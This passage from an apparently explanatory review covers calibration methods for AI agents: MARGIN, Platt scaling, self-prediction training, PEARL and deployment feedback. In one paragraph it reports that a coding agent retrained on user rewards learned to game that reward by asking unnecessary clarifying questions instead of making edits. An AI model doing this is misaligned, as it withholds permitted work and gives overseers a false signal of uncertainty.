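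If the chance of a rating depends only on whether the answer was right, unequal reporting biases the intercept b in Platt scaling but not the slope a. It adds ln(r_pos/r_neg) to the log-odds of success among rated answers at every confidence level, where r_pos and r_neg are the rates at which right and wrong answers get rated. When wrong answers are ten times as likely to be rated, the fitted b is too low by ln(10), or about 2.3. Engineers could therefore learn a from plentiful volunteered ratings and use a small number of randomly requested labels to set b.

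### Results on a pool of 18 models

Armstrong tested MARGIN on 18 open-weight models, none of them at the current frontier. To test changing workloads, Armstrong had nine of these models answer one set of tasks and then a different set. Every method received the same outcomes and kept what it had learned when the tasks changed. The table gives the ECE after each change. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming exercises, and the BigCodeBench tasks are much harder. The last column covers a change from science and technology questions to harder business questions.

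| Correction | HumanEval to BigCodeBench | MBPP to BigCodeBench | Science to business questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| MARGIN | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Online Platt scaling | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Histogram with gradual forgetting | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Histogram of the last 200 outcomes | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

Two other methods, based on each model's accuracy over its last 200 answers, did about as badly as the last row. MARGIN's small lead over Platt scaling was clear on the coding tasks but not on the business questions. This test also used a cruder version of Platt scaling than the one Gupta and Ramdas propose. It took the stated confidence itself as input instead of its log-odds, so before any feedback it turned a stated 90% into 71%. In three other tests, one with harder mathematics problems and two with stricter checks of the same programs, most comparisons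 between the online methods were inconclusive.

Much of MARGIN's advantage over the histograms probably comes from averaging mainly over the last 25 or so outcomes in each band. BigCodeBench supplied only 144 tasks, so even after the last one, a window of 200 outcomes still contained results from the easier HumanEval exercises. When Armstrong slowed MARGIN's updates so that its averages reflected about 200 outcomes, its ECE after the switch from HumanEval rose to 0.47, worse than the histogram's. Using one confidence band instead of three and removing the adjustment for bands with few outcomes each made almost no difference after the switch.

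The order reversed when the methods started on BigCodeBench without earlier feedback, with four of the five other methods, including Platt scaling, having a lower ECE than MARGIN. This may be because MARGIN initially relies on the stated confidence and needs dozens of outcomes to stop doing so, while a window of past results is useful almost immediately.

On BigCodeBench, models in the pool that stated higher confidence tended to pass fewer tests. When one of two models was right and the other wrong, the more confident one was right only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. MARGIN raised this to 63%. It also chose better answers from the full pool on two of the three coding benchmarks.

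| Benchmark | Right answer chosen, stated confidence | Right answer chosen, MARGIN | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 94.5% | 95.3% | 0.8 (inconclusive) |
| MBPP | 87.9% | 92.3% | 4.3 |
| BigCodeBench | 13.9% | 27.9% | 14.0 |

The size of these gains depends on how the coordinator breaks ties. The top answers tied on stated confidence in 60–79% of tasks, and the coordinator broke these ties by a fixed order of model names. With random tie-breaking, the gains would be 8.8, 10.6 and 12.8 points, all of them clear. The comparison doesn't show that pooling 18 models is better than using the strongest one alone.

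### When only the chosen answer gets a score

In those experiments, the coordinator learned whether each model's answer was right. This is realistic when the answers are programs that it can run against a set of tests. But a user normally sees only one answer, so at best the coordinator learns whether that one was right.

Armstrong simulated this by giving every method full feedback on the first workload. On the second, each method received only the outcome for the model with the highest corrected confidence. MARGIN's ECE on BigCodeBench rose from 0.13 to 0.46 after HumanEval, and from 0.12 to 0.42 after MBPP. The increase was between 30 and 34 percentage points, depending on the order in which the test processed the answers. The ECE covers all the models' answers, including those the coordinator didn't choose.

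A rough calculation suggests that the shortage of labels could account for most of the increase. Suppose each of nine models was right on 90% of the earlier tasks and is right on 20% of the new ones. Each model's tracked accuracy then starts 70 points too high, and each outcome removes 4% of the remaining gap. If every model gets an outcome on all 144 tasks, the gap averages 12 points over the whole run. If the models share 144 outcomes evenly, each gets only 16, and the gap averages 52 points. These averages are close to what Armstrong measured.

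How the coordinator chooses models also affects which ones get labels. A model whose confidence is too high gets chosen, fails, and is replaced by another whose outdated score is still high. But a model whose corrected confidence is too low may never be chosen, so no outcome can raise that confidence again. The cup-carrying robot got stuck in a similar way when its interval became too narrow for it to ask for help.

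The increase was smaller when the workload changed less: about 6 points for the business questions and for the mathematics problems, and no clear increase when only the tests became stricter. The other methods' error also rose on BigCodeBench. Platt scaling's ECE rose by 40 points after HumanEval, to 0.55, and MARGIN still had the lowest error. Armstrong suggests occasionally checking the answers that the coordinator didn't choose, but didn't test this.

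Even this version of the test is easier than real use, because every chosen answer received a correct label. If users rated only 5% of the answers they saw, 144 tasks would yield about seven labels in total for the nine models.

### Training an agent to predict its own success

Engineers can also train the agent itself to report better probabilities. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on simulated household tasks described in text. At every step, the agent chose an action and stated the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. It made six attempts at each task, and each attempt's final outcome, Y (1 for success, 0 for failure), became the label for all its steps. The reward for a stated confidence c was 1 − (c − Y)², which is highest on average when c equals the true chance of success. Most versions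 of the training also rewarded the agent for completing the task and included a small term to keep its confidence from collapsing to a single extreme.

Training cut the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version. But only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to 8–16%. Much of the improvement therefore came from the agent learning that it usually fails. The table compares the trained agent with one that reports 5.7% at every step. The Brier score is the average of (c − Y)², so lower is better.

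| | Untrained | Trained | Always reporting 5.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05–0.12 | 0 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044–0.054 | 0.054 |
| Ranking (AUROC), first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 | 0.50 |

The constant report beats every trained version on ECE and matches the worst of them on the Brier score, but it can't rank attempts. The last row measures ranking by AUROC, the probability that a step from a successful attempt has a higher stated confidence than a step from a failed one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Training raised the AUROC modestly. After training, 56–66% of the tenth of early steps on which the agent was most confident came from successful attempts, up from 49% before training. Among all early steps, the figure was 20%.

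Failed attempts tend to last longer, so a score can rank steps well just by falling as an attempt goes on. Over whole attempts, such a score ranked steps better than the trained agent's confidence did. Hathidara therefore looked at the first three steps, where this shortcut doesn't work, and compared attempts at the same task separately from attempts at different tasks. The agent had become better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but showed no detectable improvement at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. There were early signs of this improvement in a second simulated environment.

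An operator could therefore use the trained confidence to decide at the start which tasks to give to a person. The confidence is weaker evidence for interrupting one attempt and letting the agent try again. If the labels came from user ratings instead of a simulator, this reward would also teach the agent the success rate among rated tasks, including any bias from which users respond.

### The cost of never updating

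Imperfect updates can still be much better than none when users' preferences change. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) used a public dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. They trained a small network to predict each person's ratings of four candidate responses, then let it choose one. The network received the person's rating only for the response it chose.

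One experiment simulated a change in preferences by reversing some people's ratings after the initial training, so that each of these people's favourite response became their least favourite. A network that never updated had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37 when half of the people changed, and 0.42 when three-quarters did. ECE here is the average gap between predicted and actual ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, not the gap between confidence and accuracy. When three-quarters changed, the network's choices earned an average rating of 0.48, worse than the 0.54 from choosing at random.

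Every updating method in the calibration test kept its ECE below 0.03, including one that never explored and always chose the response with the highest predicted rating. *PEARL*'s special feature is that it makes the system more uncertain about the kinds of prediction that have recently gone wrong. This improved the choice of responses more than it improved calibration.

However, the network adapted slowly. The low ECE was measured after ten passes through the same set of ratings. With half of the people changed, the average rating with *PEARL* was 0.544 after the first pass and 0.641 after the tenth, while without updates it stayed at 0.541. A real user who had changed their mind might see little benefit for some time.

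These results also seem to conflict with Armstrong's, since both systems received feedback only on what they chose. One likely reason is that *PEARL* uses a single network for all responses, so a rating of one can improve its predictions for others, whereas MARGIN learns about each model separately. The studies also differed in what they measured, since Armstrong checked the confidence of every model, chosen or not, while the *PEARL* test compared predictions with observed ratings, so it apparently covered only the chosen responses.

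### Feedback from real users

None of these calibration results came from people reacting to a deployed system. Armstrong's labels came from program tests and answer keys, Hathidara's from simulated environments, and Gupta and Ramdas's from simulations and existing datasets. *PEARL* used ratings that real people gave in an earlier study, but the researchers invented the changes in preference, and their simulation supplied a rating for every chosen response.

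Companies use feedback from users of deployed models to train the models themselves. Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. In September 2025, Cursor reported that it could release a new version of the Tab model and collect users' responses for the next round of training within two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. If people used the editor as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the suggestions the model stopped making were mostly ones that users would have rejected. Withholding them is a useful way to express uncertainty, even though the model never states a probability.

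*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company extended this approach to its coding agent in March 2026. The company turns users' responses into rewards and retrains the agent on them. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, users' dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by about 3%. But the agent also learned to avoid negative rewards by asking unnecessary clarifying questions instead of making edits. An agent trained this way may ask for help to protect its reward, in which case engineers can't treat its questions as a sign of uncertainty.

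Acceptance is also a poor measure of correctness. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, a 2026 study of a coding assistant's logs, found that developers who had accepted more suggestions in the past tended to accept more new ones. A confidence estimate fitted to acceptances would therefore partly reflect who is using the tool.

*Hedwig* (2026) comes closer to adjusting an agent's uncertainty from everyday reactions. This prototype coding agent records when developers approve or reject its commands, edit its proposals or correct its plans, and uses these records to revise its written rules about when to ask for help. The rules contain no probabilities that could be checked for accuracy, and the design has yet to be tested with users.

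No published 2026 study appears to recalibrate an agent's stated probabilities from users' reactions in deployment. Morandi and Viswanathan's ratings model estimates the quality of a whole system, not the chance that a particular answer is right. But they argue that response rates depend on the feedback buttons and carry over to new versions of the system as long as the buttons stay the same. If so, engineers could measure the ratio of response rates once and keep using it to correct b in Platt scaling. The correction would fail if the new version's mistakes were subtler, as they were after retraining in the earlier example.
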